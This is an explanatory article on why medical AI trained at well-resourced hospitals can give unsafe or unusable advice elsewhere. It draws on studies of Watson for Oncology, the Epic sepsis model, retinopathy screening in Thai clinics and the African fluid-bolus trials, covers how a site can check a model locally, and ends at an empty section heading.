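# Making AI recommendations conditional on the resources actually available

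## What it means for advice to depend on available resources

Practical advice assumes that someone can carry it out. A treatment plan, for example, depends on a pharmacy that stocks the drug, a laboratory that can run the follow-up tests, and staff who will notice if the patient gets worse. An AI system's assumptions about what is available come largely from the places whose records and writings were used to build it, and most of those places are well equipped. Its advice may be useless or dangerous at a site (the clinic, hospital, farm or district that has to act on it) with fewer people, drugs or machines.

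In *Medical AI and Contextual Bias*, the law professor W. Nicholson Price (2019) gives an example from cancer treatment. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading American cancer centre, it may make sense to give a patient a mix of powerful chemotherapy drugs with potentially fatal side effects, because specialist nurses are there to notice problems and intervene. In a community hospital without such staff, a milder treatment may be better for the same patient. A system trained only on Sloan Kettering's data cannot account for the missing nurses. Price uses the term "contextual bias" for the loss of quality that results when medical AI moves from high-resource settings to low-resource ones. It can occur even when the data contain no prejudice and the first hospital's care is excellent and fair to everyone.

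### Why medical AI comes from rich hospitals

Medical AI is attractive because specialists take years to train, whereas "an algorithm is easier to copy than an oncologist", as Price put it. Liberia had 298 doctors for 4.5 million people in 2016, and only six of them were ophthalmologists, so countries like Liberia have a great deal to gain. The help would usually come from clinical decision support, which is software that gives a health worker advice about a particular patient during care. The best-known example in 2019 was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which proposed cancer treatments based on what doctors at Sloan Kettering would do. IBM licensed it to hundreds of hospitals around the world.

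Developers mostly build medical AI systems with well-resourced hospitals, mainly because those hospitals have the data. By 2019, more than 500 medical AI studies had used a single public dataset, MIMIC, whose patients all came from one Harvard-affiliated hospital in Boston. Only about 10% of American hospitals, the well-resourced ones, kept electronic health records in 2008, so developers who want to follow patients over many years have few places to look. Turning records into training data also takes database staff, quality checks and legal work. Under American privacy rules, a hospital that wants to use patient data for research must either get each patient's authorisation or remove the identifying details. A small rural clinic is unlikely to be able to afford either.

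Developers also have a reputational reason to train at elite hospitals, since a system is easier to sell if famous doctors trained it. Price argues that data from these hospitals may also make approval by the US Food and Drug Administration easier, help a developer show due care if an injured patient sues, and persuade insurers to pay. None of these regimes requires such data, but using it looks less risky to a cautious company. The legal reasons are the most speculative part of the argument, and Price concedes that the law on liability for medical AI was still largely theoretical. But if any one of these reasons is enough on its own, supplying developers with records from poorer hospitals may not change where they train.

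The pattern has exceptions. Photographs of the retina are so standardised that it matters little where they were taken. In countries such as China, where the central government requires particular record systems, usable data come from a wider range of hospitals.

### How a model takes on the habits of a place

A predictive model is a statistical formula that estimates the chance of some outcome, such as death from pneumonia, from a patient's characteristics. Developers fit the formula to past patients. What happened to those patients depended partly on their illness and partly on what staff did for them, and the formula does not separate the two. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, express this in a relation that amounts to the following:

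p(Y | X) = Σₜ π(t | X) · p(Yₜ | X)

X stands for the patient's characteristics and Y for the outcome. π(t | X) is the hospital's treatment policy, or how often it gives treatment t to patients like this one, and p(Yₜ | X) is the chance of the outcome if they receive it. The model estimates only the left-hand side, so its predictions can be wrong at a hospital with a different policy, even if the patients are identical.

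*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that shows how this can go wrong. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the rest as outpatients. One model produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Acting on the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept their death rate low. The researchers decided against using their most accurate models, neural networks, because nobody could inspect them for other rules like this. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to data on 14,199 patients, the asthma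 pattern appeared again, but they could see it and correct it.

An accurate prediction model can still lead to harmful treatment decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival but respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited. The model still appears accurate because these patients die sooner, as it predicted.

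Large language models also take on local habits, through their training data. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then adjust it with smaller sets of labelled examples (fine-tuning). When asked what to prescribe for a child with seizures, the model tends to give an answer that was common in that material. Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) argue in *One Patient, Many Contexts* that performance depends on how closely the pretraining matches the setting where the model is used. They use the term "contextual error" for output that looks reasonable but misses critical facts about the patient or the setting.

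The source texts are uneven across languages and countries. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compared models on medical tasks in 20 languages and found large gaps, particularly for languages with few digital resources. This is evidence about language, and only indirectly about clinics. Differences between countries' professional guidelines are more directly relevant. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* cites comparisons that found only slight agreement between guidelines on common questions such as imaging of the neck. An answer that faithfully follows one country's guidance can therefore be inappropriate in another.

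### What can differ at a new site

Four things can change when a system moves, and they call for different repairs.

Patients may differ from those in the original studies. The drug clopidogrel, which helps prevent heart attacks and strokes, works less well in people with a certain gene variant. Price cites frequencies for this variant of 10–20% among people of European ancestry, 23–45% among East Asians and 40–77% among Pacific Islanders, yet 95% of participants in the initial clinical studies were of European descent.

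Measurements may differ from place to place. For example, an algorithm developed in Washington state to identify lung cancer patients likely to respond to targeted drugs did poorly in Kentucky, partly because health records there used different language.

The possible actions may differ. A hospital without a PET scanner cannot act on advice to order a PET scan.

Finally, the same action may have different consequences in different places. In the chemotherapy example, both hospitals can give the drugs, but only one can rescue a patient who reacts badly to them.

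In terms of the formula, patients and measurements both concern X. The possible actions determine which treatments t can occur. The aftermath changes p(Yₜ | X), since chemotherapy with specialist nurses and chemotherapy without them are in effect two different treatments. More diverse patient data would help with clopidogrel but not with a lack of specialist nurses. Resources mainly affect the possible actions and the aftermath, which are the main concern from here on. They also affect treatment much more than diagnosis. Whether a patient has a bleed pressing on the brain does not depend on which hospital she walks into, but the best response to it may.

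### Impossible, unaffordable and unsafe advice

Some advice is impossible to follow because the drug, machine or skill it requires is unavailable. For example, the systematic review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reports that Watson for Oncology's agreement with doctors in China was particularly low for metastatic breast cancer, in part because Chinese regulators had not yet approved a class of drugs called CDK4/6 inhibitors.

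Other advice is possible but unaffordable. The same review describes Chinese patients who refused recommended treatments because of limits on reimbursement. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* mentions another Chinese comparison, in which Watson and the doctors agreed on 79% of breast cancer cases and economic constraints were the main reason for disagreement. Two patients in the same ward may differ in what they can afford, so a list of what the hospital stocks will not show whether a patient can afford a treatment. Advice can also change a site's spending over time. Price imagines a community hospital whose software keeps recommending PET scans until the staff press for a scanner. The hospital may need one, or the software may just reflect the expensive practices of the institution where it was trained.

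In the third case, the site can follow the advice and pay for it, but not safely. Price's most detailed example concerns a surgeon who sees signs of cancer during a routine keyhole operation to remove what looks like an inflamed gallbladder. With the right skills and instruments, removing the cancer immediately gives the patient the best chance of long-term survival. Without them, the surgeon may injure the liver, or tear the gallbladder and spread cancer through the abdomen, so it is often better to stop and refer the patient elsewhere. Stopping does little harm beyond the delay. An AI system trained only where surgeons are highly skilled could easily recommend removing the cancer anyway. The example rests on one surgeon's account rather than outcome data. Clinical trials of treatment protocols transferred to poorer hospitals provide firmer evidence.

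Price worries less about impossible advice than about a drop in safety, because the user can see that the advice is impossible and ignore it, whereas a drop in safety may be hard to observe. Price is right that the user can see the problem, but slightly underestimates its consequences. A nurse working alone who receives one impossible recommendation still has to do something for the patient, and the software has not helped her choose what.

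### From prediction to actual cases

In 2019 Price could not yet point to instances of the problem, because AI that recommended treatments for particular patients was largely still in development. But evidence of mismatch was starting to appear. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice with the treatment that specialists at a hospital in Changsha had given to 149 lung cancer patients. The two agreed in 98 cases, or 65.8%.

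The 51 disagreements were not all clearly due to resources. In 34 of them, the hospital had given chemotherapy and radiotherapy one after the other, where Watson recommended both at once. The doctors said that Chinese patients often cannot tolerate the combination, an explanation that concerns patients rather than resources and that the study did not test. Another seven involved drugs developed in China that Watson did not offer. The remaining ten cover all other causes. Liu and colleagues list drugs missing from the Chinese market, prices and insurance among the causes of disagreement, but do not count them separately. They also describe a patient with active tuberculosis, for whom Watson's standard treatment might have been rapidly fatal; the doctors treated the tuberculosis first. The hospital is one of China's top 100, not a low-resource clinic, and the study measured disagreement rather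 than harm.

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, gave a language model the notes of children with epilepsy at two Ugandan referral centres and asked it to propose three drug regimens for each visit. Two paediatric neurologists then read its reasoning for 60 visits, a sample the researchers weighted towards errors. In one of the seven recurring faults, which the paper calls "drug availability blindness", the model recommended drugs that were hard to get locally and underused those on the national formulary, the official list of medicines. One neurologist pointed out that doctors prescribe valproate more often than levetiracetam because it is more commonly available.

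This is close to what Price had predicted, though milder. The neurologists found the model's answer acceptable in 104 of 120 judgments, and no patient was treated on its advice. Rajesh and colleagues attributed the errors to "Western prescribing defaults" rather than missing medical knowledge, but their own figures suggest that both contributed. At first visits where the doctor at one centre had prescribed a single drug, the general model included that drug among its three suggestions 44% of the time. A model with extra medical training, given the same instructions, did so 68% of the time. The general model reached 90% after it had drawn lessons from 50 local patients.

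### Is all medicine contextual?

Price raises an objection to the whole argument by asking why AI should be singled out when all medicine depends on context. Researchers test drugs on some populations and doctors prescribe them to others. Doctors mostly train in well-equipped teaching hospitals and then adapt to wherever they end up working.

Even if AI is no worse than the rest of medicine in this respect, people who expect it to spread expertise evenly should know that it has the same weakness. Price also argues that the weakness is harder to see in software. A doctor who looks up a treatment in a reference book can read that it needs resources the clinic lacks and choose something else, but the doctor gets no such warning from an algorithm that gives no reasons. This argument is weaker for language models because they can write out their reasoning, which is how the neurologists caught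 the errors about drug availability. It still applies where nobody on site is trained to judge what the model has written.

Price considers the reply about learning the most important. People expect machine learning systems, unlike pills, to improve with use, so they may assume that a system will adapt to a poor clinic once it is working there. It can adapt only if data on its performance flow back to the developer, and poor clinics are the least likely to have the means to collect those data. Price therefore favors public investment in data infrastructure, alongside rules requiring evidence from different settings.

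The Ugandan results suggest that the barrier may be lower than it looked in 2019, since notes on 50 patients, kept in an ordinary clinic spreadsheet, were enough to change the model's prescribing considerably. But specialists staffed both centres, and a rural health post may have neither the notes nor the expert prescriptions to learn from. As Rajesh and colleagues acknowledge, local prescriptions also reflect shortages and prices as well as clinical judgment, so a model that learns from them may keep recommending a worse drug after a better one becomes available.

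## Checking a model at a site it was not built for

Before a clinic relies on a model built elsewhere, it can test the model on its own patients. This is called external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place or period not used to build it. Developers usually report results for patients they set aside from the original data. That guards against some errors, but those patients had the same hospital, scanners and staff as the patients used to train the model.

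### The steps of a local check

The site first runs the model on its own records without showing clinicians the output, so that the output cannot change anyone's care and distort the comparison. Each prediction may use only what the record contained when staff would have needed the answer. If the input includes an order for antibiotics, for instance, the prediction is partly based on a diagnosis a doctor has already made. The site should also count the patients for whom the model gives no usable result, since published accuracy figures may leave them out.

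Next, the site measures how well the model ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Take every possible pair of one patient who turned out to have the condition and one who did not. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the patient with the condition, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ · P(s₁ = s₀)

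Here s₁ is the score of a random patient with the condition and s₀ is the score of a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that predicts double the true risk for every patient has the same AUC as one that predicts the true risks.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. To check it, the site groups patients by predicted risk and compares each group's prediction with the share who had the outcome. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% should have it. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) explains why newer models trained on millions of health records need this check too. Such a model may estimate a risk by generating 100 simulated futures for a patient and counting how many include, say, a return to hospital. If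 60 do, the predicted risk is 60%, but that is the share of simulations and may be far from the rate among real patients.

The site then chooses the score at which the model would raise an alert, and counts the alerts that staff would have to look into for each real case. The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value, or PPV, and 1/PPV is the number of alerts per case. It depends on sensitivity (Se, the share of true cases that trigger an alert), specificity (Sp, the share of other patients who do not) and how common the condition is (q):

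PPV = Se·q / (Se·q + (1 − Sp)(1 − q))

Suppose a model has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At a site where 7% of patients have the condition, staff look into about three alerts for each case they find. Where 1% have it, they look into more than 17, even though sensitivity and specificity are the same. A site can raise the alert threshold to match its staffing, but it will then miss more cases.

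The last step needs someone who works at the site, because the statistics from the earlier steps don't show how staff would respond to an alert. For a sample of the alerts, that person writes down what staff would have done next, with which supplies, and how soon.

### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether neural networks for reading X-rays worked at outside hospitals. They knew of no earlier test of this. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on patients whose images were not used in training. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

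| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other. Their smaller drops in performance in Indiana could have been due to chance, because the data there included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

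The network trained on both hospitals' images reached an AUC of 0.931 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set, but within either hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Most of the apparent gain came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, so just ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

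To confirm the explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A buyer of a model trained at several hospitals should therefore ask for the AUC at each one separately.

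Differences in patients and measurements, two of the four kinds of difference between sites, caused this failure. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images also labelled an image as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Images differed even within one hospital, where the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different makers and a network could tell their images apart every time.

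Results can also differ between two sets of patients from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays from a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original set and 0.67 on a second set, although the two collection periods overlapped by more than ten months.

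### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use medical record software from Epic Systems, which also supplies a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the original version of the model against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019.

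Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Even counting only the first alert for each patient, just about one in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

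Epic replied that Michigan had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. This is a fair point about the false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

The main cause was again measurement, this time of the outcome. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors noticed, at the time they noticed it. A later study of 77,000 adults supports this account. The University of Michigan's *Widely used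 AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model looked accurate on predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when clinicians already suspected it.

Differences between patients also affected the results. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external evaluations of the original version.

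Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version at the same sites. The 2021 result is therefore out of date for hospitals that have switched, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

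The new version still raises many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case beginning within the next 12 hours, or four to eight to catch one beginning at any later point in the stay. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. Moving a model to a poorer hospital does not always make it worse. The highest AUC came from a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who cannot pay, and the lowest from Michigan's large academic centre, where sepsis tended to develop later and in more complicated patients.

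Resources did matter in one respect, because the new version cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong, Currey and colleagues had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The researchers point to differences in workflow, patient numbers and access to a laboratory to explain the range. A clinic that sends its blood samples to another town would get no early warning for such patients.

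The clinic might not even be able to run the same check. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a sample for culture and given antibiotics. A hospital without a culture laboratory would find almost no sepsis by that definition, even if many of its patients were dying of it.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry aims to screen 60% of these patients every year. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist elsewhere, and getting a result can take up to ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google developed a system that reads the photographs with more than 90% accuracy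 and can, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

In an earlier test on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, the system missed fewer cases that needed referral than human graders did, but raised slightly more false alarms. The test included only photographs that were clear enough to grade.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when nurses used the system. They regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months to interview nurses and watch them screen patients. Before the system arrived, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and usually got an answer one to two weeks later. Most nurses could tell that an eye was abnormal, but not how serious the damage was.

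Image quality was the first obstacle. Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject photographs below a certain standard, to avoid unreliable results. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39%. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

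The system also had to upload each photograph to the internet for analysis, and slow connections at several clinics removed much of the benefit of an instant result. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. at a clinic that screened only ten people in its first two hours.

Patients whose photographs were rejected were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were especially frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected photograph. Under the old arrangement, an ophthalmologist had looked at the photograph remotely and decided whether the patient needed to come in, but now these patients had to travel without that review.

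The researchers changed the rule during the study. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review ungradable photographs together with the patients' medical records, and referred only the patients who needed it. This spared some patients worry, missed work and an unnecessary trip. It also took some of the specialist time that the system was supposed to save.

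Nurses also saw advantages in the system, which let them identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Some hoped to learn from its readings, or to use them as evidence when doctors dismissed the nurses' own readings ("They don't believe us", one nurse said).

Three of the four differences between sites affected these clinics. Lighting and hurried photography changed the measurements. Slow internet limited what the clinic could do during a visit. Being told to see a specialist had different consequences than it would have had in a hospital with its own eye department. A strict quality threshold is a sensible precaution where a rejected photograph delays the patient by ten minutes, but much more doubtful where the patient loses a day's wages.

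Later studies found good accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a study of 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020, in which the system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of 4,537 patients drawn at random from more than 600,000 whom the system had screened. For severe or worse disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system had graded the cases it missed as moderate disease, so the researchers put the rate of clinically important misses at zero.

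Poor-quality photographs also occur in richer countries. MDedge reported on an American comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% of those from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the photographs in primary care.

### What local data can repair

Recalibration keeps the model and corrects the risks it reports. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to local patients whose outcomes are known:

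log-odds(new risk) = a + b · log-odds(old risk)

Changing a raises or lowers every predicted risk, which suits a site where the condition is more or less common. Changing b spreads the risks out or draws them together. If a hospital like NIH adopted Mount Sinai's pneumonia network, and the two hospitals differed only in how common pneumonia was, recalibration would turn a predicted risk of 50% into about 2%. A correction that large is plausible, since Zech and colleagues found a calibration slope of 0.047 for this network at NIH, where 1 would be ideal. But as long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so the AUC would remain at 0.717.

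Retraining or fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can also improve the ranking and adapt the model to unfamiliar patients, scanners or ways of writing notes. But it needs many more local cases with reliable outcomes. Indiana's 3,807 X-rays were too few even to measure the joint network's AUC precisely (the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885), and a rural clinic may have far fewer. Like the model trained on Ugandan prescriptions, a retrained model may also reproduce habits that result from shortages.

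The second Epic model suggests what fine-tuning might achieve, but not how much fine-tuning contributed to its performance. Epic changed the type of model at the same time and trained the new one on a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. All four health systems fine-tuned the new model, so Wong, Currey and colleagues had no untuned version to compare it with.

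*Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) calls for external validation and recalibration before clinical use. In its sample of clinical AI papers from 2019, more than half of the datasets came from the United States and China. The paper's advice is sound where patients or measurements differ, but recalibration would have done little for the Thai clinics. Training on poorer photographs might have reduced the number of rejections, but it could not have recovered parts of the retina hidden by shadow. Fixing the other problems required better lighting, a faster connection and a different referral rule. Software can sometimes remove such obstacles. The review *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* includes a screening project in India that used a smartphone-based camera and a system that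 works offline.

### Accurate advice that nobody can follow

AUC, calibration and PPV are all calculated from the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, neither of which records what the site can do about a positive result. For a diagnosis like retinopathy, the three measures don't reflect this at all. Given the same patients and equally good photographs, they would be identical at a clinic beside an eye hospital and at one a day's journey away.

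In the Thai study of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred for eye disease, an ungradable photograph or poor vision. If Thailand met its goal of screening 60% of its 4.5 million diabetic patients in a year, and the same share needed referral, about 850,000 people would be told to see a specialist, or more than 4,000 for each of the country's 200 retinal specialists. Other ophthalmologists could see some of them, and the referral rate might fall once the worst cases had been treated. Still, an accuracy test would count every correct referral as a success, even if the patient never got an appointment.

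## Why following part of a well-resourced protocol can do harm

Referring a patient to a specialist with no free appointments wastes the patient's journey. Starting a treatment that the site cannot support can do much more harm. Hospitals that lack some of what a protocol requires are often told to follow as much of it as they can. This is good advice only if the remaining steps still help without the missing ones. A theorem from economics explains why they may not. In two African trials of treatment for severe infection, more patients died when doctors gave more of the standard treatment.

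### The theory of second best

By the 1950s, economists could list the conditions an economy must meet to be efficient. For example, every industry must be competitive, and polluters must pay for the damage they cause. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if a government cannot meet one of these conditions, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy and may make things worse.

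Suppose a monopoly runs a polluting factory and the government cannot control the pollution. Monopolists restrict output to keep prices high, so this one pollutes less than competing firms would. Breaking it up would meet one more condition for efficiency, but the harm from the extra pollution may exceed the benefit of lower prices.

The reasoning is not peculiar to markets. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends it to the choice of normative principles, and it applies to a treatment protocol in much the same way. Here are some invented survival rates for patients with a severe infection:

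| | With intensive care | Without intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid fluids | 95% | 88% |
| No rapid fluids | 93% | 91% |

The full protocol, rapid fluids with intensive care, has the best result. A hospital without intensive care that follows as much of the protocol as it can ends up with 88%, the worst result in the table. Doctors at a well-equipped hospital see only the left-hand column, where fluids save two more patients in every hundred. Their experience is a reliable guide for the other hospital only if fluids have the same effect in both places:

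f(1,1) − f(0,1) = f(1,0) − f(0,0)

Here f(b, c) is the survival rate, b is 1 if patients get rapid fluids and 0 if they don't, and c is 1 if intensive care is available and 0 if it isn't. Some steps probably come close to this. For example, an antibiotic kills bacteria whether or not a ventilator is available. Other steps may not come close, and a hospital cannot use the theorem to determine which ones do.

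Economists have argued about whether a simple rule could work anyway. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) reports Ng's view that, when neither the ideal nor the true second best is within reach, meeting the conditions one at a time is the best policy under quite general circumstances. Lipsey disagrees, because the effect of any one change depends on its context. *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) criticises general rules for piecemeal improvement on similar grounds. "Follow as much of the protocol as you can" and "abandon the protocol if anything is missing" are both rules of this kind, and the theorem supports neither.

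### Fluid boluses for children in East Africa

In shock, too little blood reaches the organs. The usual treatment in rich countries begins with a bolus, a large volume of fluid given quickly into a vein. Training programmes recommend up to 60 ml per kilogram of body weight within 15 minutes. Children who do not respond then need intensive care, with a ventilator and drugs that support the heart. Most children in African hospitals received no boluses, and it seemed possible that many were dying for lack of a cheap treatment.

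The FEAST trial (Fluid Expansion as Supportive Therapy) tested this, and Kathryn Maitland and colleagues reported it in *Mortality after fluid bolus in African children with severe infection* (2011). Six hospitals in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda enrolled 3,141 children aged 60 days to 12 years. All had a severe feverish illness with signs of poor circulation, and were barely conscious, struggling to breathe, or both. More than half had malaria. The trial excluded children with severe malnutrition or gastroenteritis.

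The researchers randomly assigned each child to a bolus of saline, a bolus of albumin (a blood protein), or no bolus. The boluses were 20 ml per kilogram early in the trial and 40 ml per kilogram later, with a further 20 ml per kilogram after an hour if circulation was still poor. All the children received a slow drip of maintenance fluid and antibiotics, as well as malaria drugs if they had malaria and a blood transfusion if they were severely anaemic.

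The hospitals treated the children on general wards, where staff could support breathing only for short periods, using a hand-squeezed bag and mask. Maitland and colleagues feared that fluid would collect in the children's lungs, so they chose smaller boluses than American and European guidelines recommend.

Within 48 hours, 111 of 1,050 children (10.6%) had died in the albumin group, 110 of 1,047 (10.5%) in the saline group and 76 of 1,044 (7.3%) in the group without a bolus. This was about one extra death for every 30 children who received a bolus. The gap persisted at four weeks, when mortality was 12.2%, 12.0% and 8.7% respectively. The safety monitoring committee had recommended stopping enrolment early. All 29 children in a separate group with very low blood pressure received a bolus because the researchers thought it unethical to withhold one. Eighteen died, but without a comparison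 group it is impossible to tell whether the bolus helped.

A doctor at the bedside could easily have missed the harm, which is the kind of hidden loss of safety that worried Price. After an hour, signs of poor circulation had disappeared in 43% of the children who received a bolus and 32% of those who did not, and death rates up to that point were similar. *Mortality risk over time after early fluid resuscitation in African children* found that the risk of death peaked in both groups about 30 minutes after children joined the trial, but then fell more slowly in those who received a bolus.

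The researchers had expected any harm to come from too much fluid in the lungs or brain, but few children showed signs of either. In their 2011 paper, they tentatively suggest other explanations. In shock, blood vessels narrow and reduce blood flow to less vital tissues. This may protect the child, and a bolus may undo it too quickly. The bolus may also damage tissues as blood returns to them, or affect the heart or lungs in ways that are hard to detect on a ward.

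### A sepsis protocol in Zambia

*Effect of an Early Resuscitation Protocol on In-hospital Mortality Among Adults* (Andrews, Semler and colleagues, 2017) tested a package of treatments in adults with sepsis and low blood pressure. The trial ran from October 2012 to late 2013 at a 1,500-bed national referral hospital in Zambia, and the analysis covered 209 patients. Their average age was 37, about 90% had HIV, and most were malnourished.

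The 106 patients in the protocol group were to receive two litres of fluid within an hour and up to two more over the next four hours. If their blood pressure stayed low, they received dopamine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). The protocol also recommended a transfusion for severe anaemia. For the other 103 patients, the hospital's doctors decided on fluids, vasopressors and blood as they normally would. A study nurse checked patients in both groups every hour for six hours.

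In those first hours the protocol group received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid, compared with 2.0 litres in the usual care group. Fifteen protocol patients (14.2%) received a vasopressor, compared with two (1.9%).

The protocol was adapted from one that had reduced deaths among 263 adults at an American emergency department. The American version used a catheter in a central vein to measure pressure near the heart and judge how much fluid to give. The Zambian hospital had no such catheters, so staff checked the patient's neck veins for swelling. Dopamine was the only vasopressor available, although newer studies had found better results with norepinephrine. Because intensive care beds were scarce, 208 of the 209 patients stayed on general wards without ventilators.

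In the protocol group, 51 patients (48.1%) died in hospital, compared with 34 (33.0%) in the usual care group. The trial was small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 percentage points. Among patients researchers could trace at 28 days, 67.0% of the protocol group had died, compared with 45.3% of the usual care group.

Andrews and colleagues think that rapid fluids may have filled the lungs of patients already weakened by malnutrition and infection, and that this was often fatal without a ventilator. Breathing or oxygen levels worsened in 35.8% of the protocol group and 22.3% of the usual care group. Swollen neck veins were a poor warning sign. Staff stopped fluids early in only nine protocol patients because of them, compared with 32 because breathing or oxygen levels had worsened. The researchers concluded that this sign was not a safe substitute. They also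 suspect that dopamine contributed to the deaths.

### What caused the extra deaths

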